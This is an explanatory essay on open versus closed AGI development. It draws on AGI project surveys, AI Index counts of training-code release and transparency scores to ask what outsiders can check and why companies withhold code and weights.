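# Open and closed development of AGI, and what published code lets outsiders check

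## What an AGI project can publish and what each item lets an outsider check

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains. People usually contrast it with narrow AI such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov but could do almost nothing else. An AGI project is a research and development effort whose members say they are trying to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) applied a similar test to list such projects around the world. It left out groups that worked only on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) unless they explicitly said they wanted to build AGI. The list includes university laboratories, one-person efforts, OpenAI, and Google's London-based AI company, DeepMind.

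Some AGI projects put their source code online, some release a finished model for download, and some sell access to a model that stays on their own computers. What an outsider can check depends on which of these a project does and on how its system works, because code matters far more in some designs than in others.

### Code in hand-built systems and in trained ones

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. In many older AGI projects, it was most of what an outsider could inspect. These projects built cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind in which programmers write memory, reasoning, attention and every other part by hand.

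OpenCog, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, has published its code since 2008. It stores its knowledge in a graph database as "atoms", which are terms and logical formulas. A rule engine chains rules to derive new formulas from old ones, and explicit formulas give each conclusion a probability and a confidence. A separate component directs attention to some atoms over others, because the number of possible inferences would otherwise become unmanageable. If OpenCog reached a strange conclusion, a reader with the code and the contents of the database could in principle trace it back rule by rule. The code is most of the system, but the stored knowledge also matters, and one component evolves small programs of its own.

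A neural network, by contrast, can be written as a function *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the input (a question, say) and *θ* stands for the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Programmers write *f*, a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, but training sets *θ*. Training begins with more or less random weights, runs the network on a batch of data, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this on the next batch, across trillions of words of text for a large language model. The same code produces gibberish before training, and a different model if it is trained on different data.

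Someone who has only the code of a trained network knows how the developer made the weights but not what the model will do. The weights also take up far more space than the code. According to aicentral's newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can reach several hundred gigabytes.

The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, draws the same contrast between large language models and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, and anyone can read it and reliably rebuild the working program from it. But even the creators of a large language model have trouble repeating their training run. An outsider who retrains a published model should therefore expect a close match to the original, not an identical copy.

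### The items a project can publish

For a trained model, "the code" is one item among several:

- research papers, which describe methods and results in as much detail as the authors choose;
- training code, which prepares the data and trains the network;
- inference code, which loads the weights and runs the model;
- the weights, sometimes with intermediate checkpoints (copies saved at stages during training);
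- the training data, or a description of it;
- test results, from the developer's own measurements of ability or of dangerous behaviour;
- safety procedures, meaning the organisation's rules on when a system is too dangerous to release or to train further, and on who decides.

A project can publish any combination of these, and the common labels stand for particular combinations.

### Open source, open weights and closed development

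Open source means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in October 2024. Under that definition, people must have the system in the form a developer would want for changing it in order to exercise those four freedoms. For ordinary software, that form is source code. For machine learning, OSI requires the developer to release the weights and other parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system (including the code that processed and filtered the data), and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

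OSI's demand for training code goes beyond what it asks of ordinary software, which can be called open source even if the programmer used a proprietary compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program). OSI treats the two differently because compilers are standard products and training code is not, so nobody else could continue the work on equal terms without the developer's own version.

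The definition's treatment of training data is disputed. It lets a developer keep some data private, such as medical records, if the developer describes the data in detail. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objected that this makes no sense, because training data programs a neural network and is therefore its source code. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) reported that the critics Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens were still unconvinced. Missing data was one of the main complaints against the definition. Others doubted that the term "open source" could apply to AI at all.

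OSI answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data, and that the volunteers who helped draft the definition ranked the training and data-processing code as more important for modification. It adds that requiring all data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This is a reasonable defence of a definition meant to protect the right to modify, but the definition is weaker as a standard for inspection. OSI itself grants that training data is important for studying these systems, and a reviewer checking whether someone planted malicious examples in the data needs the data, or at least a way to search it. A model can qualify as open source even if outsiders cannot see some of its training data.

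K2 Horizon, a family of six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, is a current example of an open-source release. It shows why it helps to check what can be downloaded before relying on that label. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* covered the launch on 3 September 2026, and the institute's founder, Eric Xing, told the agency that researchers could retrace the models' development and reproduce the results. The licence was in order from the start, but Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted the day after the launch that the promised training data was still missing. By November, *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) listed the pre-training data among the released material, along with checkpoints from every stage, training logs, all the training code and the pipelines that produced the data.

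A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, usually without the training code and data. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* gives several recent examples, including Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. People who download such a model can run it on their own hardware and fine-tune it by training the weights further on their own data, but they cannot see how the developer produced the weights. Companies often call these releases "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) objects to that usage and treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or fails. OSI reports that when volunteers tested the definition, the language models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components, restrictive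 legal terms or both.

In closed development, an organisation keeps the code, weights and training methods internal, even if the public can use the product. For example, customers use Anthropic's Claude through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which they send text and receive replies. The weights never leave the provider's servers, according to aicentral. The term "closed" applies to how a company handles a particular system, not necessarily to everything the company does. Reuters contrasts K2 Horizon with the closed practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss.

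### Black-box and white-box access

Someone who can use a model through an API but can't download it has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for many tests, such as asking the model for help with a cyberattack or measuring how often it gives false answers. But the provider may put filters between the user and the model, and it can change the model without notice or withdraw it. aicentral mentions two Claude models that Anthropic had just retired from its API. Every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working, and a reviewer who wanted to repeat an old test on them could not have done so.

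White-box access covers a model's weights and internal computations. A reviewer can record which parts of the network respond to which inputs, change those parts and see what happens, or fine-tune the model to find out whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed. The tests run on a fixed version of the model with no filter in the way. Published weights give everyone this access, though a developer can also grant it privately to chosen reviewers. Even with this access, nobody can understand a model by reading its hundreds of billions of weights the way a programmer can understand OpenCog's rules by reading them.

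Someone with a model's weights can copy it exactly and still be unable to reproduce it. According to OSI's account of open weights, an auditor without the training code or checkpoints cannot find out when a bias entered the model. Checkpoints let researchers answer questions like this. Ai2, an American research institute, released 1,707 checkpoints for five small models so that researchers can look for the point in training at which an ability appears (*Introducing Olmicro*, 2026). Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) says that users can trace the larger Olmo 3 models back to their training data.

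Reproducing a model takes computing power, even when everything is published. Ai2 says that pre-training the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one machine with eight specialised chips. The largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on sixteen such machines. The biggest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion weights, and although it uses only 23 billion of them at a time, few universities could afford to repeat its training run.

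The table compares each item against four things an outsider might want to do. The first row covers hand-built systems, and the rest cover trained models. The last row is included for comparison, because selling access to a model doesn't publish anything.

| What the project releases | Reproduce the system? | Test its behaviour? | Inspect its internals? | See how the organisation manages risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
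| Full source code of a hand-built system | Largely, though stored knowledge matters too | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research papers | Rarely; authors leave out too much | No, only read the authors' results | No | Only what the authors choose to report |
| Training code | Only with data and computing power | No | The design, without the learned weights | No |
| Inference code | No | Only with the weights | The design, without the learned weights | No |
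| Weights, with inference code | No, only copy it | Yes | Yes (white-box) | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | They help to check a repeat run | Yes, at each saved stage | Yes, including changes over time | No |
| Training data | Only with training code and computing power | No, but it helps in choosing tests | No, but it helps to explain what one finds | At most, what the developer filtered out |
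| Test results | No | Only at second hand | No | In part: what the developer measured |
| Safety procedures | No | No | No | The rules, but not whether staff follow them |
| Paid interface only | No | Yes (black-box) | No | No |

### What code and weights leave out

An outsider cannot answer the question in the last column from released code or weights. The data-processing code might include a filter that removes, for example, papers on dangerous viruses, which would be evidence of one precaution. But the code would not show who in the organisation can stop a release, whether anyone tested the model before staff began to use it, or what happened the last time a test went badly. An outsider learns these things from written procedures, internal records and interviews, and written procedures describe only what the organisation intends to do.

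The definitions also treat openness and safety separately. OSI states that its definition does not guide or enforce responsible development, which it considers a separate conversation. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded whether a project publishes code and how far it engages with safety as two independent attributes. Under their scheme, a project could publish all its code and openly dismiss safety concerns, or publish no code and have staff working on safety full time.

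### Safety review and monitoring

Outsiders may want access for two purposes, safety review and monitoring. Safety reviewers examine whether a project's system and practices are safe, usually starting with a system they already know about. Monitoring means finding out whether a project exists, how capable its systems are and how it is run, so someone who monitors may not yet know that there is a system.

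Information that helps outsiders review a model may be of little use for monitoring its developer, and the reverse is also true. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can review that model for years afterwards. For monitoring, the weights show roughly what the company could do at the time of release. They don't show the successor already in training, or a stronger model that only the company's own staff use. Conversely, a government might learn that a company has started an unusually large training run but have no way to judge whether the result will be safe.

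Published code makes small projects easier to find. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and their list includes entries such as He4o and NDEYSS that they describe only as GitHub projects. They counted a project as active if it had posted any visible update in the previous three years, even one that showed no technical progress, because the research might be going on in private. Their total was a lower bound because a project that wants to stay hidden will not publish anything. Earlier writers they cite proposed global surveillance for such cases.

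## Whether open code release has declined

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, published a survey of AGI projects in 2017, and Fitzgerald and colleagues drew up a second in 2020. Both record whether each project puts its source code online. The share of projects with open code fell from 56% in the first survey to 46% in the second because the second search was wider. Hardly any project closed its code between the two dates. The surveys also cover few of the companies that now lead the field. Those companies' releases from one model to the next do show a decline in openness, at least for code.

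### How GCRI compiled its lists

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active AGI projects. According to GCRI, Baum reviewed 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of AGI projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar and drew on what he already knew. Much of this material is academic literature, and 20 of the 45 projects were based at least partly at universities.

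Fitzgerald and colleagues kept all of these methods and added searches of GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of companies, along with suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 active projects, 39 of them new to the list. Of the new projects, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. The old methods alone would have found only 13.

GCRI sorted the projects into three groups. A project is open if anyone can download some source code related to its AGI work, and restricted if it shares such code only on request. Every other project counts as having no code, even if it publishes code unrelated to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that deciding which code relates to AGI requires interpretation, so other researchers might classify the projects differently.

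The standard for "open" is low. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, counts as open because it has some code on GitHub and a similar site, although people need an account to use its AGI platform. DeepBrainz, an Indian company, has spoken in favour of making code available to everyone, but it counts as having no code because its own GitHub profile contains none. LIDA, a cognitive architecture from the University of Memphis, counts as restricted because people must register before downloading anything and commercial users are asked to buy a licence.

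These groups can also hide a real closure. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat began building by hand in 1984, was available as open source from 2001 to 2017 and has required a licence since then. GCRI classed it as restricted in both surveys, so the comparison does not show its closure.

### The apparent fall from 56% to 46%

A longer list would make the two surveys hard to compare, so Fitzgerald and colleagues worked out which of the newly found projects had already existed in 2017. They identified 25, of which 24 were still active in 2020 and one, BasicAI, had stopped. Adding these to Baum's 45 gave a fuller list for 2017. They then applied the same coding rules to all three lists.

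| List | Projects | Open | On request | None | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 2017, as Baum found them | 45 | 25 | 3 | 17 | 56% |
| Active in 2017, after the wider search | 70 | 32 | 3 | 35 | 46% |
| Active in 2020 | 72 | 33 | 5 | 34 | 46% |

The top two rows describe the same year, so any difference between them must come from the search. Of the 25 extra projects, 7 (28%) had open code and 18 had none. The open share was twice as high among the projects Baum had found.

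The same subtraction, applied to the survey's other columns, shows that 21 of the 25 projects were at private companies and one was at a university. All but one fall into the two smallest size classes, which run up to about 15 full-time staff. Baum had found projects through journals and conference proceedings, which led him to academic groups, most of which publish code, but not to these small start-ups, most of which don't.

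The bottom two rows come from the same search and differ only in date. The share of projects with open code barely changed between them, from 32 of 70 in 2017 to 33 of 72 in 2020.

This explains two statements in the 2020 report that look contradictory. In their summary, Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the projects in the new survey as "less open-source" than those in the old one, but in the body they find "no significant change in open-source projects between 2017 and 2020". The summary compares the first row of the table with the third, and the body compares the second with the third. Both statements are correct, but someone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that AGI projects had been becoming less open. The online summary also uses the phrase "less open-source", but open code isn't among the changes it lists between 2017 and 2020.

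The paper also suggests that the many private companies among the new entries could indicate a more competitive and less cooperative field. The figures give little support for such a trend, because most of those companies already existed in 2017 and Baum's search had missed them.

Only one of the 33 projects in both surveys changed its open-source status. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company, went from releasing no code to releasing open-source code.

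These 33 projects are the best evidence of stability, because GCRI examined each of them twice. The evidence is weaker for the projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues first examined in 2020, because, as they point out, nobody can search GitHub as it stood in 2017. If a company founded in 2016 posted its first code in 2019, they might well have credited it with open code in both 2017 and 2020. They could therefore have missed a modest change among small start-ups.

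They took the flat result as a sign that the debate on "publication norms" (when AI researchers should withhold results) had not yet affected AGI projects much. That seems right, though three years is a short time for a debate to change habits.

### Universities publish code and companies mostly don't

The survey's clearest pattern is the difference between types of institution, which the table shows for 2020. Four projects (Soar, FLOWERS, OpenAI and SingularityNET) belong to two types and appear under both.

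| Type of institution | Projects | With open code | Share open |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| No formal institution | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Private company | 39 | 14 | 36% |
| Listed company | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Of the four university projects without open code, two offered it on request. Some of the other groups are so small that one project shifts their percentages by 15 points or more, so only the gap between universities and private companies deserves much weight.

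That gap matters because projects were already shifting from universities to companies. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of university projects fell from 21 to 15, and the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39. At the 2020 rates, one would expect a shift of that size to reduce the number of open projects by about two, which is too few to notice in a list of 72. Fitzgerald and colleagues expected the shift to continue. Several of the remaining university projects had leaders near the end of their careers, and projects tend to stop when such people retire or move on. If that continued, the share of projects with open code would gradually fall even if no project changed its policy.

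Nobody can check this against a newer edition, because GCRI does not appear to have published one.

### Where the surveys stop short

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most deep-learning projects because there were too many to examine one at a time, and they would have swamped the rest of the list. They acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look substantially different from their picture of it.

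The leading developers of late 2026 all train large neural networks, but the 2020 list includes only some of them. GCRI looked carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba and Amazon and found none. Alibaba has since become one of the main publishers of open-weight models. GCRI classified Google Brain, where much of Google's work on language models took place, as narrow AI. The list also lacks Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

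The survey also counts every project equally, regardless of size. Of the 72 projects, 53 were in the two smallest size classes, and some looked like one person's hobby. Four had roughly 50 or more full-time staff, and the largest employed over 100 times as many people as the smallest. The 46% figure therefore mostly reflects what small projects do and doesn't measure how much of the world's AGI work anyone can read.

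The survey classified both OpenAI and DeepMind as open, citing OpenAI's GitHub page and DeepMind's GitHub page and the open-source section of its website. Both companies did publish code there, so the classification is correct by the survey's rule. But Fitzgerald and colleagues gathered their data between June and September 2020, and in June of that year OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, then its most capable language model, without releasing the weights or training code. OpenAI still has code on GitHub, so a new edition of the survey would presumably mark it as open again.

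### What the leading developers released from 2019 to 2026

The best way round that problem is to follow each company's main models and ask what came with them.

In October 2019 Google researchers released T5, a language model whose largest version had 11 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the tools to rebuild the training data. T5 was among the largest language models of its day, and its release came close to what the Open Source Initiative would later require of open-source AI. Google's practice for its largest models had changed by 2022, when it described PaLM, with 540 billion weights, in a long paper but released neither weights nor code. Its Gemini models have been closed from the start. Since 2024 Google has also published Gemma, a family of smaller models with open weights.

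OpenAI was already withholding some of its work in 2019. That February, it announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and said it would not release the full model because of the risk of misuse. It published a much smaller version with code for running it, then larger versions over the following months, and the full weights in November. It never published the training code or the data. By the terms used here, GPT-2 was a delayed open-weight release, though people often remember it as the last open model before OpenAI turned to closed development.

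OpenAI also withheld the weights of GPT-3, but its paper gave the model's size, architecture and mixture of training data. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out all of these, as well as the computing power and training method used.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone may download, modify and use commercially. They were its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, but OpenAI again kept the training code and data private. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its most capable model at the time, without releasing the weights. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model.

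Meta became more open with its weights but less open with its code. In May 2022 it announced OPT, a model the size of GPT-3. Researchers had to apply for the weights of the largest version, but anyone could read the training code and the logbook in which the engineers noted crashes and restarts. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, again with weights for approved researchers only, and someone leaked them within days. Starting with Llama 2 in July 2023, Meta let the public download the weights under a licence with some restrictions, so far more people could use Llama 2 than OPT. But it published only the code for running and adapting the models, not the code with which it had pre-trained them, so outsiders could learn less about how it had made Llama 2 than about how it had made OPT.

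Meta's commitment to open weights then weakened. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a case for open source as the company's main approach to AI, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) presents the two statements together.

Meta's later releases fit the more cautious statement. In April 2026 it released Llama 4's successor, Muse Spark, as a hosted service with no weights to download. Axios covered the launch in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). But in August Meta published the weights of another model in the series, Muse Glimmer, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta now decides whether to publish weights model by model, much as OpenAI and Google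 do.

Chinese companies took over the role Meta had played. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and of its reasoning model, R1, a month later, under a licence that allows almost any use. Alibaba released most of its Qwen3 family on similar terms in 2025. By September 2026 the strongest open-weight models included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to the comparison in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

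These companies have often published detailed papers, and DeepSeek has released some of the software it uses to train models efficiently, but they have not released their complete training code or a usable account of their data. Chinese developers also keep some models closed. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, the largest model in its generation. K2 Horizon, which was released with its training code, data and checkpoints, remains an exception among large models from any country.

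### Counting models released without training code

A chronology like this one depends on which models the writer picks. The yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gives a broader count. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, uses a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field. Epoch's staff choose "notable" models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance or many citations.

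Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came out without their training code. Four came with training code under an open-source licence. The other 11 either had training code under a more restrictive licence or had an unclear status. In 2020 the database contained about as many models with open-source training code as with no training code. By 2023 most models came without training code, and the gap has kept widening.

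This is the strongest evidence of a decline in code release, though it has some weaknesses. Epoch keeps adding models to its database, including old ones, so its totals change. The chapter counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter counts 59 and 35. But even if all 14 extra models came with open training code, which is very unlikely, 80 of 109 models (73%) would still lack it.

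Some of the decline since 2020 could simply reflect a shift in who makes notable models, from universities to companies. GCRI's figures suggest that companies publish less code than universities, and in 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models, while universities alone produced one. Three companies (OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11) made 44% of the total, so their policies strongly affect the overall release rate. The shift can't be the whole explanation, though, because individual companies also changed what they released. Google published the training code for T5 but not for PaLM, and Meta published it for OPT but not for Llama 2.

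The chapter's figures for access to the models themselves look different. In 2025, 45 of the 95 models were available through an API, the most common arrangement, and the number available only in this way has grown steadily since 2020. The next most common was open weights with no restrictions on use. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training code, so counting open weights would give the opposite impression of the same year from counting open training code.

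These counts also help explain why GCRI found 46% of projects open while only 4% of Epoch's models came with open-source training code. GCRI asked whether a project had published any AGI-related code, whereas Stanford HAI asked whether the training code for a particular model was available to anyone. DeepSeek would count as open in GCRI's survey because of its GitHub page, but its R1 model would count as released without training code. The five years between the figures and the different mix of projects also matter, but the two questions differ too much for the figures to show a decline.

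Outside notable models, the volume of public code has grown greatly. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, and uploads to Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, have tripled since 2023. Very few of these are attempts to build AGI, and most are tools, applications and adapted versions of models that someone else trained.

### What developers disclose in writing

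Developers are also publishing fewer written details about their models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest systems. As a result, the highest *reported* number of weights is now a misleading guide to model size. It has stayed near a trillion for three years, probably because the companies with the biggest models stopped reporting it, while Epoch's outside estimates of computing power kept rising.

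A separate Stanford project scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. It began in October 2023 with ten developers and 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses what it pays the people who label its data. The average score was 37 out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Six months later the researchers scored 14 developers on the same indicators, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average had fallen to 40.

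Too much changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index to conclude that companies became about a third less transparent. The 2025 index was the first to revise the original indicators, and it scored four companies for the first time (Stanford University, 2025). It covered 13 companies in all, so at least five of the 14 from 2024 were not in it. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own models, and the index team wrote the reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). These two kinds of report are hard to compare, because a company can include information about its own models that an outsider would never find.

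Companies that appear in both editions offer a fairer comparison. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and that of Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Tougher indicators would lower every company's score, so it helps to compare each company with the average. Meta went from 2 points above the average to 9 below, and Mistral from 3 points below to 22 below. Tougher indicators alone would not explain these relative declines unless they lowered these two companies' scores much more than most.

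The choice of model may also have affected Mistral's score. The company became known for open-weight models, but the 2025 score is for Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it has kept private.

Developers that release open weights are, on average, more open about other things too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five developers with open weights outscored the eight without them, both overall and in every area the index covers. But three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, landed in the bottom half of the ranking, so the group's lead depends heavily on the other two. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek-R1, but they will find little about, for instance, the energy used to train it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists DeepSeek and Alibaba among ten companies that disclosed no key information on environmental impact.

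Closed developers left out more basic information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators about the model itself, which include its size, components and architecture. Customers who use a model through an API depend on the developer to disclose these facts, most of which they could work out themselves if they could download the weights.

### Projects, code and weights have gone different ways

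There is no good evidence that AGI projects in general have become less likely to release their code. The share with open code stayed at about 46% from 2017 to 2020, and the higher figure for 2017 comes from a list that left out many small companies. The share since 2020 is unknown, so any claim that it has fallen is a guess. A new survey might well find a lower share if universities have continued to drop out.

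The leading developers do publish less training code than they used to. The AI Index count is lopsided enough that its uncertainties don't change this conclusion, and the records of Google and Meta show the same decline within individual companies. But OpenAI did not publish the training code for GPT-2 either, and by 2020 about half of the notable models whose code status was clear already came without it. OpenAI made a larger change when it stopped publishing weights for its main models and later stopped describing the models.

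Although the release of code has declined, capable models with open weights are far more plentiful in late 2026 than in 2019 or 2020, and the introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls them "more competitive than ever". They now come largely from China, and the supply depends on a handful of companies that could change their minds, as Meta did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, though OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of less capable ones. Outsiders can therefore run and inspect a larger number of powerful models than in 2020, but seldom the most powerful ones, and they can rarely see the training code for any of them.

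## Why projects keep their code private

OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for leaving so much out of its GPT-4 technical report, but did not explain how much each one counted. In an interview with The Verge that week, in March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said safety was a less pressing reason than competition for the time being, but that he expected this to change.

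Few developers explain clearly why they keep their code private. Outsiders mostly have to infer a company's motives from what it withholds, when it began withholding it, and how it earns its money. The motives usually suggested are commercial rivalry, fear of misuse, theft and copying, lawsuits over training data, and national security. One company can have all of these motives at once, and several of them would lead it to keep the same things private.

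### Commercial rivalry and profit-R&D synergy

Training a leading model takes many experiments, most of which fail. The training code records the choices that worked, so a rival who could read it would avoid paying for the failed experiments. Published weights give away more, because any hosting company can then sell access to the model without having paid to train it.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models cost users 70–90% less than closed models of equal ability. A company that publishes the weights of its best model can expect to lose much of the premium it could charge for a closed model.

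Google's research policy shows a commercial motive. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that they would publish papers only after the company had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Its sources, current and former researchers, also described a reluctance to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. These accounts are mostly anonymous, and someone close to the company disputed a claim that it had blocked a paper on security flaws. But if the account of unflattering results is right, fear of misuse can't explain the reluctance to publish them, because learning that Gemini lost a comparison wouldn't help a criminal.

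This motive should be strongest when long-term research towards AGI already brings in short-term profits, a condition that Baum's 2017 survey named "profit-R&D synergy". Baum was mainly interested in regulation. According to GCRI's summary of the survey, policy could become much more difficult if AGI research were profitable for companies in the near term, because they would then have more to lose from restrictions.

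The same reasoning applies to code, though Baum did not make that argument. As long as AGI research earns nothing, a project loses little by publishing it and gains reputation and recruits. Once each advance also improves a product, publishing it gives competitors the improvement. One would therefore expect a project to keep more of its code private as its work becomes useful, and to continue publishing whatever it cannot sell.

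Fitzgerald and colleagues found only "hints" of this synergy in 2020. They thought the growing number of corporate projects might be a sign of it, but general enthusiasm for AI could have produced the same growth. They also suggested that commercial secrecy might be one reason so many of the private companies had no public code. Only 3 of the 45 projects at for-profit companies named profit as a goal, so the companies' stated goals were little help.

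The synergy is much easier to see now, because the leading developers sell the same models that they regard as steps towards AGI. It is still incomplete, because these models bring in large revenues but not always enough to cover costs. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024, and investors made up the difference. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had raised its total to more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Investment on that scale can give developers the same reason as profit does to keep their code private, since investors are partly paying for a lead over competitors.

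Some projects stay private before they have anything to sell, which the synergy does not predict. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that were already active in 2017 but had no public website until later, perhaps because they were in "stealth mode". Fear that someone will copy an idea may be enough to keep a project private.

### Fear of misuse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or add a filter. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. A company that keeps its work private for this reason would be expected to withhold the weights of dangerous models, release those of weaker ones, and not object to publishing facts that would not help an attacker.

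An email Sutskever wrote on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, is the best evidence that such worries came before money. He was discussing an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so quickly that people have no time to respond. He argued that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. Until then, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" (quoted in UPI, 2024). Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, replied "Yup", according to OpenAI.

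OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk accused it of having become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) described the emails as showing that Musk had accepted that OpenAI would not make AGI open source. OpenAI chose which emails to release and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But Sutskever was writing privately, years before the company had a product to protect, so his email is better evidence of his motives than a later press statement would be.

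Other emails show that rivalry was also present from the beginning. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from the court case and OpenAI's own posts, includes one that Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same message, he proposed a structure under which the technology would belong to the world.

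In its 2018 charter, OpenAI publicly stated what Sutskever had expected privately. It was still publishing most of its research, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

OpenAI has acted on this worry with more than GPT-2. In the summer of 2025 it postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety tests, and its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI released the weights after concluding that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. It would have had less reason to run that experiment if it cared only about sales.

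### Theft and distillation

A company can also lose its work without publishing it. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly involved with Chinese firms. Competitors can also copy some of a model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to develop competing models from its outputs.

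Companies that fear distillation can be expected to hide things even from paying customers. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the long chain of reasoning the model writes before it answers. The reasons it listed included "competitive advantage", user experience, and keeping the raw reasoning useful for monitoring the model.

Fear of theft explains why companies spend money on security and limit what their own staff can see, but it doesn't explain why they keep their code or weights private in the first place. Nobody needs to steal what a company gives away, so a company has reason to fear theft only after it has decided, for some other reason, not to publish.

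### Lawsuits over training data

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright. Publishing this data, or even a list of sources, gives writers and publishers evidence they could use in court. Tan and colleagues add that the law on reusing data is unclear and differs between countries, so sharing a dataset is risky even for groups that want to be open.

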